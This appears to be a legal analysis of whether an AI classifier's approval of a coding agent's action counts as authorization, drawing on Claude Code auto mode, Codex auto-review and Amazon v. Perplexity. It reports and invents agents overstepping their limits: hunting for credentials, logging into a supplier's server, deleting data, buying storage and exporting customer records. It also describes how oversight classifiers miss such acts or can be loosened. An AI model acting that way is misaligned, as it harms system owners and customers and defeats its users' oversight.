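# Legal authorization when a classifier, not a person, approves an AI agent's action

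## How a classifier comes to approve an action, and what "authorized" can mean

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions on computers. A person types a goal, the model proposes a step, a surrounding program runs the step and returns the result, and the model proposes the next one. Each step is an action, such as changing a file, running a command, opening a web page or placing an order, and one task may take hundreds of them. In law, "agent" has an older meaning. A legal agent is a person or company that acts for another, the principal, with the principal's assent and under the principal's control. Whether software can be an agent in this sense is a legal question, and we can't answer it from the fact that both are called agents.

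The older safeguard against a bad action is the permission prompt, which shows the person the command the product is about to run and waits for a yes. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, still offers this as Manual mode, which stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people click by reflex, though it doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the prompts probably concerned harmless commands. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff had avoided prompts by telling the product to allow every command beginning with "python",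 which comes close to allowing anything.

Both companies responded by replacing the person with a second program. An approving classifier is a separate program, usually an AI model, that lets a proposed action run or blocks it. A machine approval is the classifier's decision to let one action run without a person reviewing that action. A standing permission is different because a person gives it in advance for a class of actions. The colleague who allowed all "python" commands gave a reckless standing permission, but still chose its wording. A machine approval may let an action run even though no person has made a choice about that kind of action.

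### Auto mode in Claude Code

Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 as an opt-in feature. The launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommended using it in isolated environments and warned that the classifier might let a risky action through where the user's intent was ambiguous. From August 14, new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user had already chosen another default. In the last week of October, Anthropic began extending it to new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. By late November, current versions of Claude Code started in auto mode on every plan, in both the terminal and the code editor VS Code, and showed a notice the first time.

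Scripted runs, which start without anyone at the keyboard, are an exception. In the newest versions they begin in Manual mode, and any action that needs approval fails unless someone has arranged approval beforehand. So a person who wants an agent to work overnight in the default auto mode opens an ordinary session and leaves it running.

Most actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code first compares each action with written rules, which a user or administrator can set to allow, deny or ask. It then allows read-only actions and edits to files in the project folder, with exceptions such as the product's own settings. Everything else goes to the classifier, including operating system commands, web requests and calls to outside services. Claude Code handles the most drastic deletions separately. If the agent tries to delete the user's entire home folder, the terminal shows a prompt with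 a two-minute countdown, and the command does not run if nobody answers.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's actions other than simple lookups, and a file of project instructions written by the user or the team. It does not receive the agent's own prose or the contents of the files and web pages the agent has opened. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the engineers left out the prose because an agent can produce persuasive justifications ("the user implicitly approved this earlier"), and they wanted the classifier to judge what the agent did. Without this material, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked the job up or made it up. This description covers the checks that Claude Code itself sends. In many sessions, the check now happens on a server as part of the session's requests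 to the model. In a direct connection, that server is on the developer's side.

A program that stands in for a person needs some test of what the person agreed to, and Anthropic has written one down. It has four tiers:

1. Hard denials block an action whatever the user has said.
2. Soft denials block destructive acts that a person might well intend, such as putting new software into live use.
3. Exceptions lift soft denials for routine patterns. Anthropic supplies some, such as installing software packages that the project already lists, and a user or administrator can add more.
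4. The user's explicit intent lifts any soft denial that remains, provided the user's message directly and specifically describes the action.

The written rules for the last tier are strict. "Clean up the repo" does not authorize a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a software project, but "force-push this branch" does. The engineers add that "can we fix this?" is a question, not an instruction. An approval normally covers one action, and a later action of the same sort needs another approval unless the user granted the first as a standing one. The classifier also enforces limits that the user sets. If the user writes "wait until I review before deploying", it blocks deployment until the user lifts the limit, even if the agent thinks the condition has been met. The classifier rereads such limits from the conversation at every check, so a limit can be lost when the product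 condenses a long conversation to save room. Anthropic advises anyone who needs a guarantee to write a deny rule.

The built-in hard denials include sending code, secrets or other sensitive data to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. But this holds only under the default settings. A user who writes a list of hard denials and omits the marker that stands for the built-in ones removes the built-in ones. A destination that someone has listed as trusted also no longer counts as "outside", so the agent may send data to it.

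When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code pauses auto mode and goes back to asking the user for approval. If the classifier returns no verdict, the action does not run. Approvals never trigger a prompt to the user, so a session in which the classifier approves every action can run overnight without involving a person.

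Several parties can shape those verdicts. Anthropic writes the fixed part of the classifier's instructions and the default lists, and revises the lists from release to release. An administrator can add entries for a whole organization, and a user can add personal ones. Files inside the project folder cannot change the classifier's rule lists, since the folder may have come from a stranger. Claude Code combines all these entries, so a user cannot remove an administrator's soft denial but can write an exception that defeats it. Only the separate deny rules, which Claude Code applies before the classifier, bind the user firmly. One machine approval may rest on wording from the developer, the employer and the employee together, and anyone who later asks whose decision it was will need to see the settings in force that night.

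The engineers tested the launch version of the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, and it let 17% through. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Fifty-two cases is a small sample, and Anthropic has since changed the model and the rules. It has also reported that the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than 1,053 paid testers did. The pattern in the errors is more informative than the rate. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the classifier recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it accepted "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as consent to a force-push, a mistake that an employer or a court could also make.

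### Auto-review in Codex

The operating system confines Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to a sandbox, a restricted area in which it can read files, edit its working folder and run local commands without network access. The agent must request approval to do anything outside the sandbox. Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, sends that request to a second AI agent instead of a person. The sandbox's limits stay the same, and OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the product's reference page, calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant".

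Codex users or their administrators must choose machine approval before it can occur, whereas Claude Code users may have it without choosing anything. This difference matters a good deal for the law. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* gives "user" as the default reviewer in Codex, and someone has to change that setting before a machine can approve any action. In the ChatGPT desktop app, Auto-review appears in the permissions menu only after users enable it in the general settings, and OpenAI's guide to that menu, *权限* (the Chinese-language edition), recommends asking for approval for most tasks.

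The Codex reviewer receives more information than its counterpart at Anthropic. It gets a compact transcript with the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, the relevant actions and their results, and the exact request, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also do read-only lookups, though it rarely does. So if the agent has opened a web page that forbids what it is about to do, the Codex reviewer may receive the text of that page, while the checks that Claude Code sends would leave it out.

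User permission is one factor in judging risk. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead where the policy allows them. High-risk actions need enough user authorization and must not match a deny rule. The policy prohibits critical-risk actions outright. OpenAI lists the main targets as leaks of private data to untrusted destinations, searches for passwords and other credentials, lasting damage to security settings, and irreversible destruction. Trębacz and colleagues explain that an explicit request from the user weighs in favour of an action that looks risky.

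When the reviewer refuses an action, the agent receives the reasons and an instruction to find a materially safer way or stop and ask the user. Three refusals in a row, or ten among the last fifty reviews in the same turn, end the turn. A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve the action for one retry. This approval covers only that exact action, and the reviewer still checks the retry. It may refuse again if the policy doesn't let the user authorize that kind of action. If the reviewer crashes or times out, the action does not run.

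OpenAI publishes the default policy with the product's code. An organization can replace the part that describes its own circumstances, and a user can write a local policy, but the organization's version takes precedence if the two conflict. Administrators can also restrict which kinds of reviewer their staff may use.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the fence and were not reviewed. The reviewer checked the other 720 and approved 713. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer way in four cases and stopped to ask a person in three. The ratios will vary with the work and the settings, but they give a fair idea of how rarely a person now sees an individual action before it happens. Trębacz and colleagues caution that the system doesn't guarantee security. In their tests, the reviewer refused 90.3%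 of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped.

Snowflake, a data-platform company, also has an auto mode in its agent, CoCo. A classifier compares each action with the user's requests and the earlier actions in the session. If the classifier fails, the user gets the ordinary permission prompt. Snowflake's *Permission modes* warns that this mode "isn't a security boundary", because its decisions are probabilistic.

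### The night at the backup server

An invented case puts the legal questions in one place. At the end of the day an engineer finds the company's backup server full. The engineer opens a session with an AI agent, types "free up space on the backup server", and goes home with the session still running. A classifier approves actions in this session because that was the product's default, and the engineer never touched the setting. During the night the agent does the following:

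1. It finds a password in a settings file and uses it to log in to a supplier's server, part of which the backup server mirrors. It deletes old archives there. The supplier's terms forbid automated access.
2. It orders a year of storage from a storage company, for $4,800.
3. It copies customer records to the new storage.

The classifier passes all three acts. Nobody looks until morning.

The product in the story is fictional, but some of the events have happened. In incidents that Anthropic's engineers adapted from their internal log, one agent hit a login error and began searching settings files for other credentials, and another took "clean up old branches" as a reason to delete branches on a remote server. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. Most of those deletions happened with full access switched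 on and without a sandbox or Auto-review, so they are evidence of the mistakes agents make but little evidence of what classifiers let through.

A real classifier running on Anthropic's default rules should block the first and third acts. The rules list irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session and sending sensitive data to outside destinations as actions to block, and the engineers say it should also stop a search for stray credentials. The order is less clear. Anthropic's published list has no entry for purchases as such, so the classifier would have to catch it under the general aim of blocking whatever goes beyond the user's request. ChatGPT Wallet, a payment feature OpenAI introduced on November 13, 2026, handles buying differently. The person reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then authorizes each purchase with a face or fingerprint scan, according to *Mga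 note ng pag-release*, the Filipino-language edition of OpenAI's release notes.

The classifier could still have approved the acts in two ordinary ways. It may have interpreted "free up space" too broadly, which is the error Anthropic found in most of the classifier's misses. Or someone may have loosened the rules. For instance, an administrator may have listed the storage company as a trusted destination months before. The case doesn't specify which happened, because an investigator wouldn't know on the first morning. The login was the first action the classifier could have blocked. The agent may have found the password without any approval, since an agent in Claude Code can read files in its project folder without a check.

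### Whose permission, and permission for what

At least six parties could say that their permission mattered that night. The user is the engineer, who gave the AI agent its task. The deployer is the engineer's employer, which put the agent to work. The developer made the agent and, in products like those above, also the classifier and its default rules. The system owner is whoever is entitled to decide who may enter a given computer. That is the supplier for the supplier's server and the employer for the backup server. The counterparty to the order is the storage company. The sixth party is the customers, whose records are now held by a company they may never have heard of.

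The classifier took account of very few of them. Anthropic and OpenAI both base their tests on what the user has said, within limits that the developer and the deployer have set. Such a test doesn't consider the supplier's ban on automated access unless somebody writes the ban into the settings or the conversation or, with Codex, the agent happens to open the page that contains it. The customers have no way to influence the test either. A machine approval is evidence of how a program interpreted one person's instructions, not of what anyone else has permitted.

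Anthropic's engineers use "authorized" to mean only that the user's words cover the action. A legal argument about the events of the same night needs five different ideas, which people easily confuse.

- Authorized access is entry to a computer that its owner, or someone else entitled to decide, has permitted.
- Authority is a legal agent's power to change its principal's legal position, for example by signing a contract.
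- Attribution is the legal rule that treats a machine's act as the act of a particular person.
- Consent is a person's own agreement to something, such as a payment or a use of personal data.
- Liability is the duty to answer for a loss afterwards, usually in money.

An act can pass one of these tests and fail another. If the employer had given the engineer complete freedom to manage storage, that would help establish authority but not permission for the login, because an employer cannot grant access to someone else's computer. An act can also be attributed to a company when authority is missing. Contract statutes use the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without an individual reviewing what it does, and a rule can attribute the program's order to the company even if the program was not anyone's legal agent.

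It makes sense to ask first whether the owner of the supplier's server permitted the access, because nothing the engineer or the employer intended can supply that permission. If the owner did not permit it, the next question is whether anyone had the state of mind that a criminal offence requires, given that the only human involved was asleep. The third question is how far the engineer's words reach under agency law, including whether leaving a default in place counts as assent. The fourth is how contract law and attribution apply to the $4,800 order. The fifth concerns the payment and the customer records, for which a statute may require a particular person's own consent and not accept anyone else's. Liability comes after these questions, but the answers don't settle it, because a person may be liable for an act that nobody authorized. Proposals for new liability rules, and advice to companies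 on what permission to write down, make sense only against that background.

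## Whether the owner of the computer permitted the access

In the invented case, the AI agent began by logging in to a supplier's server with a password it had found in a settings file. The main American law on such a login is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking statute. Congress passed it in 1984 to cover computers that the government used or that held national security or financial data. In 1996 Congress extended it to any "protected computer", which now includes any machine used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce. In practice, that covers nearly every computer connected to the internet, including the supplier's server. A violation is a crime, and a victim with large enough losses can also sue.

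The provision that matters most here is 18 U.S.C. 1030(a)(2). Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, listed what a company that sues under it has to prove:

1. The defendant intentionally accessed a computer.
2. The defendant had no authorization, or exceeded the authorization it had.
3. The defendant obtained information by doing so.
4. The information came from a protected computer.
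5. One or more people lost at least $5,000 within a year as a result.

The $5,000 threshold applies to lawsuits, and a prosecutor can charge the basic offence even if it isn't met. The next section discusses the problems that the word "intentionally" raises when everyone involved is asleep.

Access and authorization are separate elements, though people often confuse them. The first is about who entered the computer, and the second is about whether they had permission. A locksmith who explains over the phone how to open a door has not entered the house, though the locksmith may be liable for something else. Wu points out in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that the parties in earlier cases seldom disputed who had entered and nearly always disputed permission. With an AI agent, it is also hard to determine who entered, because the user types the goal, the developer's model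 picks the steps, and the request may come from either one's computer.

### What courts had decided about permission

The Supreme Court's main ruling on the CFAA is *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia took money to look up a license plate in a law enforcement database. He was allowed to search the database, but his department's policy forbade doing so for private gain. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because a person does that by entering a part of the computer that is off limits to them, such as a restricted folder or database, and not by using permitted files for a bad purpose. The Court feared that the opposite reading would criminalize much ordinary computer use. Lawyers describe this as a test of whether the gate is up or down. The Court did not decide whether the gate must be a technical barrier, such as a password, or can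 be a ban written in a contract or policy, like the supplier's ban on automated access.

In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that Power violated the CFAA when it continued to access Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. Power ran a website that showed a person's contacts from several social networks on one page. In a promotion, it rewarded users for inviting others and, with their agreement, caused Facebook invitations to be sent to their friends. Before the letter, Power could reasonably have thought that its users' consent was enough. Afterwards, it needed permission both from the users, who controlled their own data, and from Facebook, which stored the data on its servers. The judges compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and brings a shotgun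 to the bank. The bank can throw the visitor out even though the friend has consented. The judges also said that breaking a website's terms of use is not enough for liability on its own, but Power had also received Facebook's letter.

In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the same court considered web pages that anyone can read. hiQ copied public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers analyses of their staff, including predictions of who might leave. LinkedIn sent hiQ a letter telling it to stop, and hiQ went to court to keep LinkedIn from blocking it. The judges sided with hiQ at a preliminary stage. They reasoned that if a site lets everyone in without a login, a visitor probably isn't there "without authorization", even after receiving such a letter. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray, recounts that the trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's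 user agreement by scraping and using fake profiles. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban, to which hiQ consented.

After these rulings, the CFAA gave fairly strong protection to servers behind a password and very little to public web pages. It was unclear whether the law barred a helper that had an account holder's permission to enter a site but not the site owner's. AI shopping agents made this question commercially important.

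### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI company, released a web browser called Comet in 2025. Comet runs on the user's own computer, as Google Chrome does, and includes an optional AI agent called the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find a product on Amazon, it takes screenshots of what the browser is showing, including the user's Amazon account, and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for each step, and the Assistant carries them out in the browser, which then requests the next page from Amazon. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's.

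Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the release that it would not allow the company's AI products into its store, and it repeated this afterward. Much of the dispute concerned the user-agent string, a label that a browser sends to identify itself. Perplexity chose not to use a label that would have revealed the Assistant and let Amazon block it. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed the label after Amazon had once identified and blocked the Assistant.

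Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the CFAA and California's counterpart, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA). In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal trial court in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains a party until the case is over, after calling the question close in a tentative ruling. She found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering password-protected accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", and that the hours Amazon's staff had spent on tools to detect and block Comet had cost well over $5,000. Her order followed the two-permission rule from *Power Ventures*. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), another law firm's briefing, concluded that an agent may break the law even where the user has let it in. The injunction never took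 effect. Judge Chesney delayed it for a week, and on March 17 Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit had put it on hold.

At the June appeal hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that one could see the user as handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to enter Amazon's computers. He added that much of the case depended on finding the proper analogy, according to a report carried by Stockopedia. Perplexity compared its Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and card details without anyone thinking that Apple has accessed the store's computers. Amazon replied that Safari displays pages, whereas the Assistant acts by itself and takes its directions from Perplexity.

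On August 4, 2026, in case No. 26-1444, the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. Judge Smith began with the text of the statute, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer. The word covers individuals and companies but not software. He wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

The judges still had to decide whether Perplexity used the Assistant to enter Amazon's computers, because a company can break in with a tool. They took the meaning of access from *Van Buren*, which describes it as entering a computer system or a part of one. For the technology, they relied on the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which EFF, a digital rights group, filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity. The brief explains that only the browser communicates with a website's server. The judges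 concluded that the user enters Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity does not enter them merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

Neither side's preferred precedent fitted the case well. The judges in *Power Ventures* had focused on authorization and assumed without discussion that Power accessed Facebook. In *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a trial court had refused to hold a company liable for a browser extension, but that extension passively collected data Facebook had already sent to the user, and the Assistant does more than collect data.

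Judge Smith also drew support from the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute against liability. The CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, and its words must mean the same thing in civil and criminal cases. On Amazon's reading, a shopper who used Comet might be guilty of conspiracy or of aiding and abetting Perplexity's unlawful entry, a result the judges thought Congress was unlikely to have wanted.

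This concern for shoppers is awkward because, if the user is the one who accesses Amazon, users are making the entry themselves rather than possibly helping someone else make it. In a comment beneath McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, law professor Eric Goldman asked where the ruling leaves users and whether Amazon could now bring claims against its own customers. *Van Buren* gives users a good argument under the CFAA, since they hold valid accounts. The Ninth Circuit didn't decide the point, because it ruled only on access and did not reach authorization.

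The judges dealt with the state-law claim more briefly. The CDAFA also covers a person who causes a computer "to be accessed", and it defines access broadly enough to include causing input to a computer. A company whose servers send every instruction might well qualify. The judges replied that the statute is still about the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, that this person was the user, and that the two claims must therefore have the same outcome. McCarthy, who had criticized the trial court's decision and welcomed the reversal, also notes that the California act is broader than the federal one. Another court might want a fuller explanation of why the two claims must have the same outcome.

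Judge Smith limited the ruling to whether Amazon was likely to win on the evidence so far. The ruling left open whether, on other facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant in a way that would count as entering Amazon's servers. It did not address tort claims, and a footnote preserved Amazon's ability to regulate entry through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray therefore warns developers against treating the decision as a safe harbor.

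### Security, and what happened after August

Amazon had also argued that the Assistant was dangerous. It said that several security researchers had corroborated the risks, and its petition for a rehearing called the product "uniquely reckless", as quoted in Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. According to Perplexity, Amazon's expert had been unable to reproduce the risks fully, and Perplexity had since dealt with them. Only one example in the expert's statement involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. The appeal judges accepted that the statement gave some support to the idea of a risk, but not enough to favour an injunction.

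The groups that supported Perplexity argued about the reach of the statute, so their arguments don't depend on whether the Assistant is safe. EFF welcomed the ruling as legally and technically correct because users, not Perplexity, operate the tool. The ACLU and the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University warned in a joint brief, *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), that liability on Amazon's theory would chill journalism and research. Reporters and researchers often study websites with automated tools that the owners would prefer they not use. If an owner's objection alone could make such work a federal crime, owners could choose who investigates them.

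Amazon's concern is still real, because an owner can't protect customer accounts very well if it can't tell a customer from a program that has the customer's password. This is a reason to give owners some legal control over entry, but it doesn't show who entered. The judges considered security only when they weighed the harm that an injunction would prevent.

On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, FindLaw reported. Amazon argued that the ruling took away an owner's control over entry to secure systems, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026). On September 10, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to have the Assistant banned, presumably the rehearing request, and left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

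Amazon then changed its approach and, on September 20, began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reported that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta said at launch that Muse can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. Shoppers who sent Muse to Amazon's store now got a notice that an unauthorized agent was violating conditions that Amazon's customers had agreed to.

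The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes both the Muse block and the complaint as resting more on contract law than on hacking law. In the complaint, Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that was contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers. If the contradiction concerns how Comet communicates, it bears on the fact that the August ruling depends on, and the judges expressly recognized that a different record could lead to a different answer.

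### Whose permission should count

Behind the litigation are four competing ideas about how to treat software that enters a computer on someone's behalf.

Under the platform's veto, an operator that has the account holder's consent also needs the computer owner's, and the owner can withdraw it by objecting. Judge Chesney read *Power Ventures* this way. The rule is clear and respects the person who owns the machine. Goldman sees its appeal, since Amazon had stated its wishes plainly and owners need some such power to fend off attacks, but he expects owners to claim more of it than they should. Wu objects that the rule lets any large website expose a competitor to federal liability merely by saying no, and notes that Amazon's own agent, "Buy for Me", completes purchases on other retailers' sites. This suggests that even Amazon might not like the rule if everyone used it, though Amazon could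 still be right about its own servers.

The August ruling depended on where the software communicates from. If the user's own computer contacts the website, the user is the one who entered. The rule fits the ordinary meaning of entering a system, and engineers can check it. However, it can treat services differently even when a user would regard them as the same. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent works on its own virtual computer, not the user's. A shopper who gives the same instruction to Comet and to such an agent gets the same item through the same account, yet in the second case the developer may be the one who entered. Ropes & Gray sensibly advise developers to keep the user's device as the point of contact. But under this rule, a developer could avoid liability by moving software from one machine to another without making the website's owner any safer.

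Orin Kerr, a law professor who writes on computer crime, would look at the relationship between the account holder and the person who uses the password. He set out this test in *Norms of Computer Trespass* (2016), and in *AI Agents and the CFAA* (2026) he called Amazon's suit an important case to follow. Under the test, a computer owner who sets up a login and issues an account gives rights to the account holder and to the account holder's agents in the legal sense. So a friend who borrows a password to pay a bill for the account holder has permission. A friend who later uses it to read the account holder's messages out of curiosity does not, because the friend is no longer acting for the account holder. The owner's objection to the friend matters less under this test than it did in *Power Ventures*.

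Wu builds on Kerr's idea, arguing that when an AI agent carries out its user's task, courts should presume that the developer inherits the user's authorization, wherever the software runs. The website's owner could defeat the presumption by showing that a particular access served the developer's own ends. A developer would be covered if it used a shopper's session to complete the purchase, but not if it used the session to gather data for its own business project.

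Wu offers several reasons. Agency law already confines delegated power to what the task requires, so courts have rules to draw on. *Van Buren* suggests that someone entitled to enter doesn't lose that right by choosing an unwelcome tool. And a criminal law should give fair notice, which is hard if guilt depends on the location of a server that the user can't see. Wu also relies on *Oracle v. Rimini Street*, a 2018 Ninth Circuit decision under the California act. Rimini sold support to companies that used Oracle's software, and it downloaded Oracle's materials for them with automated tools that Oracle's terms prohibited. The court held that taking material by a forbidden method does not violate the act when the person is generally allowed to take it.

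Under Wu's proposal, the owner has to prove that the developer strayed from the user's task. Wu acknowledges that this is difficult in practice because the owner never sees the user's instruction, but answers that the owner can examine the requests that reach its servers and obtain the rest of the evidence during a lawsuit. That may work for Amazon, but it would be expensive for a small supplier with a few odd lines in a server log.

 

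Amazon had set up a technical block against the Assistant, and Perplexity allegedly got around it by disguising the software. Wu regards the block as a contract term written in code, because the customers' passwords still worked. But a technical block is also the most obvious example of a gate. The Supreme Court has not decided whether a gate can shut out a tool while admitting its user, so a court could reasonably rule either way.

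### The British rule on consent

Under section 17(5) of the United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person's access to a program or data is unauthorized if the person is not entitled to control access of that kind and does not have consent from somebody who is. Consent from a user, an employer or a developer therefore does not authorize access unless that person is entitled to control access to the data in question.

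Consent must cover access "of the kind in question". The act counts copying data and erasing it as different ways of securing access, so consent to copy data does not cover erasing it. The House of Lords read the section strictly in a 1999 extradition case, *Allison*. An American Express employee in Florida could view the customer accounts assigned to her, but she opened others and passed on details that her associates used to forge cards. The judges held that her permission to view some accounts did not extend to similar accounts that nobody had assigned to her.

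Where the software runs also matters less than in the Ninth Circuit. The basic offence in section 1 is causing "a computer" to perform a function with intent to secure unauthorized access to data held in any computer. A developer whose server sends instructions to a user's browser has arguably caused a computer to perform a function, even if the server never contacts the website directly. The offence also requires the person to know that the access is unauthorized, which leaves much room for dispute.

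### Why a machine approval does not supply the owner's permission

The owner of an outside server usually has no say in the classifier's rules, so the classifier's approval of a login shows at most that the user wanted it and that the product's rules allowed it.

A more accurate classifier still could not supply the owner's permission. In *Power Ventures*, the users had consented, but their consent was not enough after Facebook's letter. A classifier's correct finding that a user consents can't have more legal effect than the consent itself. The classifier's approval is also unnecessary when the user does have permission. An engineer with a valid account has permission from the supplier that issued the account, whether or not the classifier is running.

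A classifier's approval of the login does not lift the owner's ban, even if the classifier has received the text of the ban, as the Codex reviewer may. The approval may also create a record that the system had received that text, which is relevant to knowledge and fault.

The position is different when the system's owner also sets the rules. The employer owns the backup server, so if its administrator writes a rule that lets the AI agent delete temporary files there, the rule is a standing permission from the owner, and the classifier only applies it. A supplier could likewise permit access to its own system by giving AI agents separate accounts or by running a classifier that decides which agents to admit. Wu describes a commercial version of this in Shopify's "Agentic Storefronts", which let AI agents find products and pay through Shopify's own systems. In such cases, an automated approval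 can count as the owner's permission because the owner chose to automate the decision.

### The login to the supplier's server

The answer depends heavily on whose password the agent found, which is unclear from the story. The employer's backup server mirrors part of the supplier's server, so the supplier most likely gave the employer an account for copying files. Suppose it did, and that the engineer's job includes using the account. The supplier's terms forbid automated access, but the supplier has never written to anyone about AI agents.

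| Test | AI agent on the engineer's computer | AI agent on the developer's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Platform's veto | The ban counts against the login on a strict reading. On the facts of *Power Ventures*, terms alone are not enough without a direct objection. | The same, and the developer would need the supplier's permission as well as the employer's once the supplier objected. |
| Where the software communicates from | The engineer, or the employer, entered with a valid account. The developer did not enter. | The developer may have entered, and must then show some permission of its own or one derived from the employer. |
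| Kerr's test | The engineer uses the account for the employer, so entry is permitted if it falls within the job. | The developer is the password borrower, and has permission only while it acts for the employer within the task. |
| Wu's presumption | The developer inherits the engineer's permission, if it needs any. | The result is the same unless the developer used the login for its own ends. |
| UK section 17(5) | Consent to copy files does not cover erasing them. | The result is the same. |

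On these facts, the entry is fairly easy to defend when the agent runs on the engineer's computer. The account was valid, and *Oracle v. Rimini Street* suggests that taking data by a forbidden method is not a violation if the taking itself was permitted, at least under California's act. Under the August ruling's approach, moving the agent to the developer's servers makes the greatest difference, even though the instruction, the password and the damage are identical, which is a good reason to doubt that location will last as the test. Still, anyone advising the developer today has to take location seriously, at least in the western states, where the Ninth Circuit's decisions bind the federal trial courts.

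The deletion is harder to defend than the entry. American law covers it mainly under section 1030(a)(5), which deals with damage to computers and data. An account meant for copying doesn't obviously give permission to destroy the originals, even if the supplier carelessly set it up so that deletion was possible. Kerr's test raises the same doubt, since the engineer wrote only about space on the backup server. How broadly to read those words is a question of agency law. Wu's exception doesn't help the supplier much, because the developer gained nothing from the deletion. An AI agent can do serious harm while serving only its user's interests, as it understands them, and a test designed to catch disloyal developers doesn't cover that harm.

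Suppose instead that the password belonged to one of the supplier's own technicians, who had left it in the file after a repair. The access would then not be permitted under any of the tests. Kerr's reasoning about borrowed passwords doesn't help, because nobody lent this one. Wu's presumption gives the developer only the authorization that the engineer had, and the engineer had none. The agent's location affects only who might be the defendant. In the nearest precedent, *United States v. Nosal* (9th Cir. 2016), former employees of a recruiting firm got into its database with the password of a current employee, who had agreed to let them use it. The court held that they acted without authorization, because the firm had revoked their access and the current employee had no power to restore it. The supplier would have an even stronger case, since its technician had not agreed to let anyone use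 the password.

If the supplier finds the morning's login in its records and writes to the employer and the developer to keep AI agents off its server, both have received the kind of direct objection that Power Ventures ignored. A second login that night would be much harder to excuse, even if the account was valid and the classifier approved the login again.

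## Whether anyone had the state of mind an offence requires

To prove that a login without the owner's permission was a crime, a prosecutor also has to show that a person, or a company acting through its people, had a particular state of mind. In the invented case, the only person involved was asleep at the time. Courts in older hacking cases seldom had to consider permission and state of mind separately, because someone who guesses a password at a keyboard almost certainly means to get in.

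### The mental element in each American offence

The CFAA treats the entry and the harm separately, and often requires a more culpable state of mind for one than for the other. Five of its offences in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* could be relevant when an AI agent enters a computer and destroys something.

| Offence under section 1030 | State of mind about the entry | State of mind about the harm | Usual maximum prison term, first offence |
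|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2), obtaining information | Intentional | None required | 1 year, or 5 in worse cases, such as those done for financial gain |
| (a)(4), computer fraud | Knowing, with intent to defraud | Part of the intent to defraud | 5 years |
| (a)(5)(A), deliberate damage | No entry needed, but the person must knowingly send a program or command | Intentional | 10 years if the harm is serious, such as a $5,000 loss, otherwise 1 |
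| (a)(5)(B), reckless damage | Intentional | Reckless | 5 years if the harm is serious, otherwise 1 |
| (a)(5)(C), other damage | Intentional | None required | 1 year |

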